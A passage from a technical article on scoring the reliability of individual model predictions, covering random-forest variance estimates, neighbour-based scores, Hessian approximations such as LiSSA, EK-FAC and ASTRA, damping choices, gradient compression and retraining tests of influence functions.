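A random forest avoids the problem with splits by averaging the predictions of many trees, each trained on its own bootstrap resample. Giving a training case slightly more weight makes the resamples that contain it slightly more likely. A single tree's prediction may jump when its data change, but the average over all possible resamples changes smoothly, so it has a derivative with respect to the weight even though the trees have no parameter gradients.

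Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, use this derivative to estimate how much the forest's prediction would vary from one training set to another:

variance ≈ Σ Cov(Nᵢ, t(x))², with the sum over the training cases.

Nᵢ is the number of times case i appears in a tree's resample, t(x) is that tree's prediction, and the covariance is across trees. If trees whose resamples include a case more often tend to predict higher values, the forest's prediction depends on that case.

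Suppose each tree is trained on a resample of group B's four labels (4, 8, 12 and 16) and predicts the mean of that resample. The covariances between the prediction and the number of times each label is drawn are then −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, respectively. The squares of these covariances add up to 5, so the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24, the same as the undamped RUE score for group B.

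With a limited number of trees, B, the estimated covariances are noisy, and squaring them turns the noise into an upward bias. Wager and colleagues correct for this by subtracting n/B times the variance of the trees' predictions, where n is the number of training cases. For 3,065 training cases and 1,000 trees, the correction is about three times that variance. With the correction, the number of trees needed grows in proportion to n instead of n^1.5. Apart from growing extra trees, the auditor needs only each tree's prediction and a record of which cases it was trained on.

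The variance of the trees' predictions measures how much a single tree would vary. Averaging removes much of that variation, so the variance is not itself a good score for the forest.

Wager and colleagues applied the method to three forests that classify email as spam. They differed in how many of the 57 features a tree could choose from at each split:

| Features available at each split | Test accuracy | Estimated standard errors |
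|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | Nearly all below 0.1 |
| 19 | 95.2% | Intermediate |
| 57 | 94.7% | High |

The forest with five features was the most stable, but it gave many cautious probabilities where the forest with 19 features made the same decision more confidently. Wager and colleagues suspect that bias mainly limits the forest with five features. If such a forest gives an email a probability of 0.5 with a small standard error, more data would not settle how to classify it.

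A prediction can be accurate despite a large standard error. In a forest that predicts fuel consumption, the estimate for the 1982 Dodge Rampage was almost exactly right but had a standard error of about two miles per gallon. The Rampage is a cross between a car and a pickup truck, and Wager and colleagues suggest that the forest did not clearly place it in either group.

*Asymptotic Theory for Random Forests* (2014) shows that the infinitesimal jackknife can estimate the variance for a large class of forests. Like RUE, however, the method is limited because it only reuses the training labels. A tree assigns the last leaf's value to every case beyond its outermost split, so the trees' predictions may be very similar for a patient far older than anyone in the data.

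### Refitting

Retraining works for any model, and unlike the frozen-split methods, it includes changes in tree structure. If the auditor reruns the whole pipeline each time, it also includes steps such as feature selection. The price is the number of training runs:

| Method | Training runs | What differs between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One per training case | Which case is missing |
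| Random subsets | 4,000 in the comparison by Brophy and colleagues | Which 70% of the cases are used |
| Bootstrap | Usually 100 or more | How often each case appears |
| Ensemble with different seeds | Often 10 to 20 | Only the random choices in training |

Leave-one-out would take 3,970 training runs for Correia and colleagues' hospital model, which is feasible for a logistic regression but not for a large network. The bootstrap is usually the better choice for a reliability score, because 100 runs provide scores for all new cases at once.

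Each forest already contains many trees, so bootstrapping a forest of 500 trees 100 times means growing 50,000 trees. Wager and colleagues describe an alternative by Sexton and Laake, who bootstrap small forests of about ten trees and correct for the extra noise. This would reduce the total to about 1,000 trees.

### Scores based on nearby training cases

The remaining methods find training cases that resemble the new case and check how many there are, what labels they have or how well the model predicts them. They don't estimate how the prediction would change.

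The trust score, from *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018), compares distances to the classes. It first discards a chosen fraction of each class, taking the cases in the sparsest regions, since these may be outliers. It then computes

trust score = (distance to the nearest other class)/(distance to the predicted class).

A score below 1 means the new case is closer to a class the model did not predict. The ratio is useful for checking the predicted class, but it is a poor measure of density. A case at a distance of 1 from the predicted class and 3 from the other class scores 3. A case at distances of 100 and 300 gets the same score, though it may be unlike anything in the training data.

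Shahbazi and Asudeh (2024), in *Reliability evaluation of individual predictions*, measure the two problems separately. Pₒ is the probability that the new case is an outlier, and Pᵤ is the probability that it lies in a region with mixed labels. They combine these into a strong and a weak warning:

strong = Pₒ × Pᵤ

weak = Pₒ + Pᵤ − Pₒ × Pᵤ

The strong warning is high only if both problems are present, whereas either one is enough for the weak warning. To compute Pₒ, they measure the distance from the new case to its k-th nearest training case and find the share r of training cases whose own distance is no larger. Then

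Pₒ = Φ((r − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, 1 − μ is the expected share of outliers and σ expresses how uncertain that share is. In one of their examples, the expected share is 20%, σ is 0.1 and r is 0.9, so Pₒ is Φ(1), or 0.84.

For two classes, Pᵤ is the entropy of the labels among the k nearest cases, which is 1 for an even split and 0 if all the labels agree. If nine out of ten agree, Pᵤ is 0.47. Combined with a Pₒ of 0.84, this gives a strong warning of 0.39 and a weak one of 0.92. For regression, the method ranks the scatter of the neighbours' labels against the scatter around other training cases, then converts the rank to a probability in the same way as for Pₒ.

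These measures can separate all the problem groups in the four-group example, which none of the gradient-based scores did alone. Suppose the distance between two cases is 0 within a group and 1 between groups, and k is 3. The third-nearest training case is then at distance 0 for groups A and B but at distance 1 for C and D, which shows that C and D have few training cases. The scatter of the labels separates B from A. But the auditor had to invent this distance, because the model identifies the groups only by name.

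Shahbazi and Asudeh deliberately leave the model out of the calculation, so the warnings are the same for every model trained on the same data. This can cause false alarms. If the labels follow a steep straight line without noise, neighbouring cases have very different labels, so Pᵤ can be high even though a linear model fits them all perfectly.

In their tests on four tabular data sets, prediction error rose with both warnings, and the correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 in absolute value. However, they calculated these correlations from averages over bands of scores, which usually gives much higher values than using individual predictions. For most of the real data sets, they also moved outliers from the training set to the test set, which makes it easier for an outlier score to succeed. The results were similar when they left the outliers in the training set.

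Nicora and colleagues do take the model's errors into account. Their procedure has two steps:

1. For each feature, find the borders of the training values in each class. The density score is 1 − mₓ/m, where m is the number of features and mₓ is the number on which the new case falls outside the borders.
2. Find the k nearest training cases and calculate the model's accuracy on them.

A prediction counts as reliable only if both numbers reach their thresholds. With ten features and two outside the borders, the density score is 0.8. Checking one feature at a time requires little computation, but it misses unusual combinations, as Nicora and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a height of 190 cm and a weight of 45 kg may each be common in the training data even if no patient had both.

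One test of the procedure used a random forest that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. The training data included only men, while most of the 3,166 test patients were women. The procedure rated 1,424 predictions as reliable, and all of them were correct, though the paper's table does not account for ten of the forest's errors. A score based on disagreement among the trees rated 2,139 predictions as reliable, of which 129 were wrong.

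This result is weaker than it looks because the forest was poor at the task. It predicted only 31 of the 478 deaths, and 1,416 of the 1,424 predictions rated reliable were for patients who survived. The procedure mostly identified patients who were easy to classify. It also rated 44% of the predictions for women as reliable, compared with 47% for men, so its ratings barely reflected the absence of women from the forest's training data.

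The density and local fit checks both use the training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to share. Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, replace each check with a trained model. For density, they use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error indicates an unfamiliar case. For local fit, they create artificial cases by adding noise to training cases, and label each as reliable or unreliable by the model's accuracy on nearby training cases. They then train a second classifier on those labels. The user needs only the two trained models, but errors in those models affect the reliability score.

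### Five scores on the same hospital data

The inventors of most of these scores tested them on data they chose themselves. Correia and colleagues compared five methods on their logistic regression for inpatient care, which was 73% accurate. They split the data at random ten times, each time retraining the model and scoring its predictions for 442 held-out patients.

Two of the methods sort the training data into clusters and give a new case a high score if it falls in a large one. A third counts nearby training cases whose label matches the prediction. The interpretable confidence measure (ICM) weights the nearest neighbours by distance and subtracts the support for other labels from the support for the predicted one. The fifth method combines density and local fit by multiplying three numbers:

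- the number of training cases within a fixed distance, divided by 9 and capped at 1
- the share of those cases whose label matches the prediction
- the share for which the model makes the same prediction

With six cases in range, five matching labels and the same prediction for all six, the score is 6/9 × 5/6 × 1, or 0.56.

The clustering methods hardly worked. For patients predicted not to need inpatient care, one method had error rates of 30% in the lowest band and 24% in the highest, and the other had 28% and 26%. The next table gives the error rates of the other three methods for the same prediction, with the average number of patients per split in brackets. A dash means fewer than one patient.

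| Reliability score | Nearby cases | ICM | Density and local fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 33% (56) | 36% (212) | 39% (65) |
| 0.1–0.2 | 43% (37) | 21% (45) | 42% (37) |
| 0.2–0.3 | 42% (25) | 23% (23) | 38% (26) |
| 0.3–0.4 | 42% (21) | 11% (44) | 40% (21) |
| 0.4–0.5 | 39% (15) | 10% (7) | 40% (17) |
| 0.5–0.6 | 26% (15) | – | 25% (22) |
| 0.6–0.7 | 23% (13) | – | 26% (31) |
| 0.7–0.8 | 23% (11) | – | 21% (44) |
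| 0.8–0.9 | 27% (12) | – | 16% (43) |
| 0.9–1 | 21% (127) | – | 8% (25) |

Among patients predicted to need inpatient care, the combined method's error rate fell from 49% in the lowest band to zero in the top two, but those two bands held only about two patients per split.

An auditor deciding which predictions to check first needs only their order, and ICM and the combined method order them about equally well. The 212 patients with the lowest ICM scores had an error rate of 36%, as did the 218 with the lowest combined scores. The 51 with the highest ICM scores had an error rate of about 11%, and the 68 with the highest combined scores had one of about 13%. Correia and colleagues conclude that the combined method is the best, partly because its scores spread over the whole range while ICM's cluster at the bottom. Reporting an AUROC for each method would have allowed a direct comparison of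 how well they order predictions.

Correia and colleagues did not run RUE, so the benchmark doesn't show whether neighbour-based scores do better or worse than influence-based ones. The repeated comparison also leaves out the model's own predicted probability. That would have been a useful baseline, because on a single split the error rate generally fell as the probability became more decisive.

### What counts as similar

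Neighbour-based scores work on any model, including one whose weights are secret, as long as the auditor has suitable training data. But most of them measure similarity by the distance between inputs, which may have little to do with how the model treats those inputs. In the hospital benchmark, sex is coded as 0 or 1 and two patients count as neighbours only if they are within 0.107 of each other. A man and a woman can therefore never be neighbours, even if their blood values are identical and the model gives sex almost no weight.

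Some methods use more information from the model. The trust score can use distances between a network's internal activations instead of between its inputs. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) combines a case's neighbourhood with the classifier's own output. On credit-card default data, this combination generally lowered the confidence of wrong predictions, and lowered it most in dense regions, where a score based on density alone would have indicated that the predictions were reliable.

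For tree models, a natural measure of similarity is how often two cases end up in the same leaf. Brophy and colleagues also give more weight to small leaves, since sharing a leaf with five cases indicates more similarity than sharing one with five hundred. They note that such measures can find the training cases relevant to a prediction better than ordinary nearest neighbours, especially when there are many features. An auditor could replace input distance with leaf-sharing in the local fit check of Nicora and colleagues, which would then measure the model's accuracy on cases that the model itself groups together.

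Similarity based on shared leaves is unsuitable for the density check. If a tree's last split on age is at 80, a 105-year-old patient shares a leaf with 81-year-olds and appears well represented. Distance between inputs ignores how the model groups its cases, so it can reveal that the training data included nobody near that age.

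## Computing the curvature of a real network

The Hessian of the four-group example is diagonal, so we could invert it by hand. In a real network nearly all the parameters interact. With d parameters the Hessian has d² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of d³ steps:

| Parameters | Entries | Memory at four bytes each | Steps to invert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 4 MB | 10⁹ |
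| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 4 million TB | 10²⁷ |

A laptop does the first inversion in well under a second. At 10¹⁵ steps per second, the second inversion would take about 30,000 years. Dawid and colleagues computed their Hessian explicitly because their network had only about a thousand parameters. Influence functions and most of the scores require only the product of the inverse matrix with one gradient, H̃⁻¹∇f. For larger models, there are ways to compute this product without constructing H.

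### Hessian-vector products

Multiplying H by a vector v gives the rate at which the training gradient changes as the parameters move in direction v. Automatic differentiation software gets this by taking the inner product of the gradient with v, which is a single number, and differentiating again:

Hv = ∇(∇L · v), where L is the summed training loss.

In the four-group example, the gradient's entry for group A is 4θ − 40. With v = (1, 0, 0, 0), the inner product of the gradient and v is also 4θ − 40, and its gradient is (4, 0, 0, 0), which is Hv, the first column of H. For any model, computing Hv this way takes a small multiple of the time needed to compute a gradient, and it needs memory proportional to d instead of d².

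To get from products with H to products with its inverse, the auditor solves H̃s = ∇f for s. The solution is also the vector that minimises

½ s · H̃s − s · ∇f.

The method of conjugate gradients finds this minimum using only Hessian-vector products. Each step moves in a direction that doesn't undo the progress made by earlier steps. In exact arithmetic it finishes within d steps, and a good approximation usually takes far fewer. The method requires all eigenvalues of H̃ to be positive, since otherwise the function has no minimum.

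Each step of conjugate gradients uses the whole training set. Using a random batch of cases at each step would be faster, but the method relies on the matrix staying the same between steps. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, note that the method tends to perform poorly with the resulting noise.

### LiSSA and how it diverges

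Koh and Liang therefore also used LiSSA, short for linear time stochastic second-order algorithm, which tolerates random batches. Starting from s = 0, it repeats the update

s ← s + α(∇f − H̃ₖs),

where H̃ₖ is the damped Hessian estimated from the batch at step k and α is a step size. On average, s stops changing once H̃s = ∇f.

Suppose H has eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01, and the prediction's gradient has a component of 1 along each eigenvector. Without batch noise, each update multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue c by 1 − αc. With α = 0.01, the error along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 100 disappears after one step. For the eigenvalue 0.01, the factor is 0.9999, so about 90% of the error remains after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000.

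A larger step size would speed up convergence in the flat direction but make the steep one unstable. With α = 0.03, the factor for the eigenvalue 100 is −2, so the error doubles and changes sign at every step, growing a millionfold in 20 steps. Wang and colleagues prevent this by keeping α below 1 divided by the largest damped eigenvalue.

A negative eigenvalue makes the recursion diverge at any step size. If the eigenvalue c is −0.5 and the step size α is 0.01, each step multiplies the error by 1.005, so the error grows about 150-fold in 1,000 steps. Someone who checks only the first few hundred steps could miss this slow growth.

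Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps, using one random image per step, for a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images. The average was accurate even though the runs didn't use every image, and a single run was enough to find the most influential ones. Deep networks are harder to estimate this way because their Hessians have a much wider range of eigenvalues.

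### A matrix without negative eigenvalues

The Hessian of a network is the sum of two parts. For a model with one output,

H = Σ ℓᵢ″ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + Σ ℓᵢ′ ∇²f(xᵢ),

where ℓᵢ′ and ℓᵢ″ are the first and second derivatives of case i's loss with respect to its prediction. The first sum is the Gauss-Newton matrix, G. For any direction v,

v · Gv = Σ ℓᵢ″ (∇f(xᵢ) · v)².

With squared error or the usual classification loss, ℓᵢ″ is never negative, so G has no negative eigenvalues. Any negative curvature in H comes from the second sum, which the approximation drops. That sum contains the residuals ℓᵢ′, so it tends to be small if the model fits its training data closely, and it is zero if the model is linear in its parameters. G can have zero eigenvalues, as in group D, so it still needs damping.

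For the same losses, G equals the Fisher information matrix. For each training input, the Fisher matrix averages the outer product of the loss gradient with itself over labels drawn from the model's own predicted distribution. It is easily confused with J, which sums the outer products computed with the actual training labels. For groups A and B, the Fisher entries are both 4, as in the Hessian. Software that computes J instead, to save a sampling step, would make the noisy group B look better constrained than A.

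### K-FAC and EK-FAC

G is as large as H, so a big network needs a further approximation. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) treats each layer separately, ignoring curvature between layers. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is the outer product of the layer's inputs, a, and the loss gradient with respect to its outputs, δ. The layer's block of the Fisher matrix is therefore an average of products of aaᵀ and δδᵀ. K-FAC replaces this average with a product of two averages:

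average of (aaᵀ ⊗ δδᵀ) ≈ A ⊗ S,

where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of δδᵀ. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first matrix by that entry times the whole second matrix. (Multiplying by the number of cases converts the averages to the summed loss.)

Inversion then becomes cheap because

(A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Its full curvature block has 10¹² entries and takes about 10¹⁸ steps to invert. A and S have a million entries each, and inverting both takes about 2 × 10⁹ steps.

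Damping breaks this identity because A ⊗ S + λI isn't a Kronecker product. The usual solution is to find the eigenvectors of A and S. Their Kronecker products are the eigenvectors of the block, and its eigenvalues are products of one eigenvalue from A and one from S. The auditor rotates the gradient into this basis, divides each coordinate by the corresponding eigenvalue plus λ, and rotates back.

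K-FAC replaces an average of products with a product of averages, which assumes that a layer's inputs are unrelated to its output gradients. For example, suppose a single weight's input and output gradient are each 1 in half the training cases and 0 in the rest. K-FAC gives an average curvature of ½ × ½ = ¼, but the true value is ½ if both are nonzero in the same cases and 0 if they are nonzero in opposite cases.

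EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, fixes this by keeping the eigenvectors but measuring each eigenvalue as the mean square of the gradients along its eigenvector. This gives the right answer in both cases here. In a larger layer the eigenvectors may be wrong, and EK-FAC still ignores curvature between layers. Convolutional layers, which reuse the same weights at every position in an image, need two further assumptions about how positions relate to each other.

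For a network with a fixed number of equally wide layers and d parameters in total, Wang and colleagues estimate that computing the eigenvectors takes on the order of d^1.5 steps. With a billion parameters, that is about 3 × 10¹³ steps instead of 10²⁷.

### Using only the last layer

A simpler approach is to treat everything below the last layer as fixed. A final layer with 512 inputs and one output has 513 parameters, counting the intercept. A laptop can compute its Hessian exactly and invert it.

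The saving can make the score less accurate. Nodet and George compared the two options on CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs in ten classes, using the AUROC for detecting misclassified test images:

| Score | ResNet, all layers | ResNet, last layer | Vision transformer, all layers | Vision transformer, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| HeC3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

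Computing the all-layer scores with EK-FAC took minutes, so there is little reason to restrict the audit to the last layer if EK-FAC is available. If it isn't, HeC3 loses less than Ho.

### Damping is a decision

Damping is often described as a numerical fix, but it can determine the result. In the example with eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01, the undamped Laplace variance is 1/100 + 1/1 + 1/0.01, or about 101, and nearly all of it comes from the flattest direction. Damping reduces that term most:

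| Damping | Laplace variance | Ho variance with unit noise | LiSSA steps with a similar effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 101 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.7 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.27 | 100 |

The Ho variance falls faster because its formula divides by the damped eigenvalue twice. RUE has the same problem, except where there are no data, as in group D.

The last column reflects Wang and colleagues' result that stopping LiSSA after J steps has about the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. With α = 0.01, stopping after 1,000 steps gives a Laplace variance of 10.5, and stopping after 100 gives 1.6. An auditor who reports a damping of 0.001 but stops after 1,000 steps has effectively used about 0.1.

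Damping can also change which of two predictions looks less reliable. Suppose one prediction's gradient is 0.2 along the flattest direction, another's is 1.5 along the middle direction, and both are zero elsewhere. Their undamped Laplace variances are 4 and 2.25. A damping of 0.1 reduces these to 0.36 and 2.05, which reverses their order.

Several rules are in use, and they give very different values:

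| Rule | Damping in the example | Laplace variance |
|---|---|---|
| Make the smallest eigenvalue at least one | 0.99 | 1.5 |
| Go 0.01 above the size of the most negative eigenvalue | 0.01 | 51 |
| Match the weight decay used in training, here assumed to be 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Take a tenth of the mean eigenvalue | 3.4 | 0.53 |

Schulam and Saria use the first rule for RUE. The rule depends on the scale of the loss, which they sum over the training cases. Dawid and colleagues follow the same rule but average the loss, so a damping of 1 on their scale equals a damping of n on the summed scale. In the four-group example, which has nine training cases, the damping would be 9 instead of 1, and group A's RUE score would be 0.11 instead of 0.28. Without damping, the score is 0.35.

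Dawid and colleagues use the second rule for their other tools. It makes the matrix invertible with as little damping as possible, but it can give the most weight to the direction where the approximation is worst. If the most negative eigenvalue is −0.5, the damping is 0.51 and the damped curvature in that direction is 0.01. The inverse then multiplies gradients along it by 100, although the loss curves downwards there. An error of 0.005 in the eigenvalue would change that factor to 67 or 200, depending on its sign. The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids this problem.

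Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss, so it contributes to the Hessian. Adding a matching term to G restores this contribution, which G lacks when it is computed from the data alone. Nodet and George found this a good heuristic on two small image data sets. Training software usually adds weight decay to an averaged loss, so the auditor has to multiply the weight decay coefficient by n when using the summed loss.

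*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) sets the damping in each layer to a tenth of the layer's mean eigenvalue. An advantage of this rule is that it doesn't depend on the scale of the loss. But a few large eigenvalues can raise the mean, and in the example the damping is higher than two of the three eigenvalues.

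Wang and colleagues instead calculate the damping from the learning rate and the number of training steps. As with LiSSA, the reasoning is that training that stops after a limited number of steps never fully fits the flat directions. For a digit classifier trained on 6,144 images, this rule gives a damping of about 32 on the summed scale, compared with a weight decay of about 6. A similar network trained for three passes through its data instead of twenty gets a damping of about 610. The rule suits an audit meant to predict what would happen if the developer repeated the same short training run on different data.

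Dawid and colleagues, citing Koh and Liang, write that their tools give meaningful results regardless of the exact damping. That may be true of the most influential training cases, but the variances in the example differ by a factor of nearly 200 between no damping and the heaviest damping. Wang and colleagues found that influence estimates became less accurate when they removed low-curvature directions, and heavy damping nearly removes them. An auditor should start from the penalty used in training and recompute the score with ten times more and ten times less damping. If a prediction's rank changes a lot, the rank depends on directions that the data barely constrain, and the auditor should report that.

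### Correcting EK-FAC

LiSSA gets closer to the right answer with more steps but is slow, while EK-FAC is fast but has a fixed error. Wang and colleagues combine them in a method called ASTRA, which multiplies each LiSSA correction by the EK-FAC inverse:

s ← s + α(P + λI)⁻¹(∇f − (Gₖ + λI)s),

where P is the EK-FAC approximation, Gₖ is the Gauss-Newton matrix estimated from a random batch, and I is the identity matrix. If P were exact, every direction would behave as if its eigenvalue were one, and a single step with α = 1 would solve the problem. From a start at zero, that first step gives the ordinary EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it.

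In tests on small fully connected networks, a nine-layer convolutional network and GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model), ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, whereas plain LiSSA can need thousands. ASTRA was also easier to tune, since one step size worked in all four settings where the two were compared, while the best step size for LiSSA varied from 0.01 to 1.

The gain was largest for the convolutional network, where EK-FAC makes its extra assumptions. The rank correlation with retraining results rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA, averaged over several trained networks. On a data set of clothing images, the improvement was large only after such averaging, which suggests that randomness in training limited accuracy more than the solver did.

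### Compressing the training gradients

Even with a perfect solver, tracing a prediction requires taking the inner product of the solver's output with every training gradient. Recomputing those gradients means another pass through the training data for each new query or batch of queries. Storing them avoids the extra passes, but each gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at two bytes per number.

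Heo and colleagues compress each gradient in three stages, working on each layer separately:

1. Multiply the gradient by H̃^(−1/2), using EK-FAC, and keep only its coordinates along the directions of highest curvature. The influence is then approximately an ordinary inner product between two such vectors.
2. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training gradients are largest on average, to reduce the coordinates further, for instance from 262,144 to 2,048.
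3. Store only the sign of each remaining coordinate, plus their average size.

For example, the coordinates (3, −1, 2, −2) become the signs (+, −, +, −) and the size 2. If the new prediction has coordinates (1, 0, 1, −1), the exact inner product is 7 and the compressed one is 2 × 3 = 6. The new prediction's coordinates keep their full precision.

They measured storage for four sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, with 2,048 coordinates per layer:

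| Model | Full gradient, per training case | Compressed, per training case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.1 GB | 29 KB |
| 7 billion | 13.0 GB | 58 KB |
| 13 billion | 25.4 GB | 72 KB |
| 32 billion | 62.4 GB | 116 KB |

The largest model also needs 481 GB of projection matrices, which all the cases share. These matrices take up more space than the compressed gradients when there are fewer than about four million stored cases. On one current data-centre chip, building the store took 0.25 seconds per training case, a rate of nearly three days per million cases.

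On GPT-2, the method predicted retraining results better with 96 KB per case than any of the rival compression methods did with 1,536 KB. For the OLMo models, Heo and colleagues only checked whether the compressed rankings agreed with those from uncompressed EK-FAC. That tests the compression but would not reveal errors in EK-FAC itself.

The compression is less suitable for reliability scores, because it discards the flat directions that reveal missing data. An auditor can measure how much variance is lost for each prediction by comparing the squared length of H̃^(−1/2)∇f, which is the Laplace variance, with its squared length after projection. In the three-eigenvalue example with a damping of 0.1, keeping the two sharpest directions retains only 9% of the variance.

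### What to use and what to store

| Model | Curvature | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10,000 parameters | Full Hessian | Its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, and all training gradients |
| Up to a few million | EK-FAC, corrected with ASTRA for important predictions | EK-FAC eigenvectors and eigenvalues, and a second set of eigenvalues for J |
| Up to billions | EK-FAC | The same, plus compressed training gradients for tracing |
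| Any size, if EK-FAC is not available | Last layer only | The last layer's Hessian and the inputs to that layer for every training case |

The size limits are rough and depend on the hardware and the number of training cases.

For RUE's large-sample formula, the auditor doesn't need individual training gradients after the initial pass. Nodet and George approximate the sandwich by measuring the training gradients, with their actual residuals, along the EK-FAC eigenvectors. If sⱼ is the curvature along eigenvector j, dⱼ is the corresponding sum of squared training gradients, and uⱼ is the coordinate of the new prediction's gradient, then

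score² ≈ Σ dⱼuⱼ²/(sⱼ + λ)².

Scoring a new prediction then takes one gradient, a rotation in each layer and a weighted sum of squares. HeC3 uses the same formula, with the leverage correction applied to the residuals in dⱼ. An auditor who stores sⱼ and dⱼ separately can change the damping for RUE without another pass through the training data. This isn't possible with the compressed gradients, because the first stage of compression already includes the damping.

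The auditor can also keep RUE's perturbed models. Schulam and Saria's algorithm computes H̃⁻¹gᵢ for every training case, which would be far too slow with an iterative solver. But each draw only needs a weighted sum of the gradients, so the auditor can compute that sum first and solve once per draw, however many training cases there are. For a model with 1,000 parameters, a hundred perturbed models fit in 400 KB, and each new audit takes a hundred ordinary predictions and no derivatives. For a network with a billion parameters, a hundred copies would take up 400 GB, so the formula is more practical for large models.

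## Checking that the influence estimates are right

An influence estimate can be wrong even with an exact solver, because the formula assumes that a small change in the data would move the trained model smoothly and only slightly. The direct way to check an estimate is to change the data and retrain the model.

### Retraining as a test

To check an influence estimate, researchers can retrain the model without the training example in question and compare the actual change in a prediction or test loss with the estimate. This leave-one-out retraining takes at least one training run per example tested, so researchers usually test a few dozen or a few hundred examples, often those with the largest estimates.

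For networks, one run per case is rarely enough. Two runs on the same data give different predictions if they start from different random weights or see the training cases in a different order. Fixing the random seed doesn't fully solve this, because deleting a case changes the make-up of later batches. If the deletion shifts a prediction by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, the auditor needs 800 runs with the case and 800 without it for the measured shift to be twice its standard error.

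The length of training also matters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi trained a network on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet and picked two test images. They removed the 50 most influential training images one at a time, and each time trained for two more passes through the data. The correlations between the estimated and actual effects were below 0.15. But when they trained for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and on the other rose by 0.066. Changes of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one image from 1.2 million.

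The linear datamodeling score avoids this problem by removing many cases at once. Wang and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training cases.
2. Train on each subset several times with different seeds, and average the resulting predictions for a new case.
3. Add up the estimated influences of the cases in each subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between these sums and the averages from step 2.

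The same retrained models are used for every new case, and Wang and colleagues average the score over 100 new cases. For GPT-2 they had to fine-tune 1,000 models. If the effects of single training cases added up and there were no training noise, the ordinary correlation in step 4 would roughly equal the correlation between the estimated and true effects of single training cases. The test can therefore assess single-case estimates without measuring the effect of any one training case.

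The estimates can have the wrong size even when the score is perfect. If the auditor trains on two of group B's four labels, the possible predictions are 6, 8, 10, 10, 12 and 14, while the influence sums give 8, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12. The order is the same, but every estimated change is half the true one. The score also ranks subsets separately for each new case, so it can't be used to detect that influence is too small by a factor of two for one prediction and five for another. Such errors would change the order of the reliability scores. An auditor who wants to rely on RUE should therefore also plot actual against estimated changes for several predictions and compare the slopes.

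### Close agreement, then fragility

Koh and Liang ran the leave-one-out test in 2017 on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. They chose a test image that a logistic regression misclassified, took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss, and retrained the model with one of them removed each time. The estimated and actual changes in loss matched closely. They repeated the test on a small convolutional network with the 100 most influential images. This time they continued training from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting again.

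Three years later, Basu and colleagues tested larger networks in much the same way. For each network they chose one test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss, and compared estimates with retraining for the 40 most influential training images. These are the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay:

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
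|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each entry comes from one test image and 40 training images, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 may be due to chance. The difference between the small network (2,600 parameters) and ResNet50 is too large to be due to chance.

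Basu and colleagues also trained tiny networks on measurements of iris flowers, for which they could invert the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. It fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when they widened a network from 8 units to 50. An approximate solver gave only slightly worse results than the exact inverse, so the solver was not the main cause of the errors. Weight decay did not always help, since the estimates for some of the CIFAR-10 networks were better without it.

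Even for the small convolutional network, the estimates were good for the 100 most influential training images but much worse for images around the 30th percentile of influence. This matters less for RUE than for a full ranking, because RUE squares the influences, which gives the largest ones most of the weight.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) thought the cause of the fragility was still unclear. They revisited the experiments and examined the metrics researchers use to validate influence estimates.

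### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) had already proposed an explanation in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They argue that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the result of retraining. They call it the proximal Bregman response function: the parameters that a model would reach if it tried to forget one case while keeping its other predictions, and its parameters, close to what they are now. For the summed loss, these parameters minimise

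Σ Dᵢ(θ) − L_r(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖².

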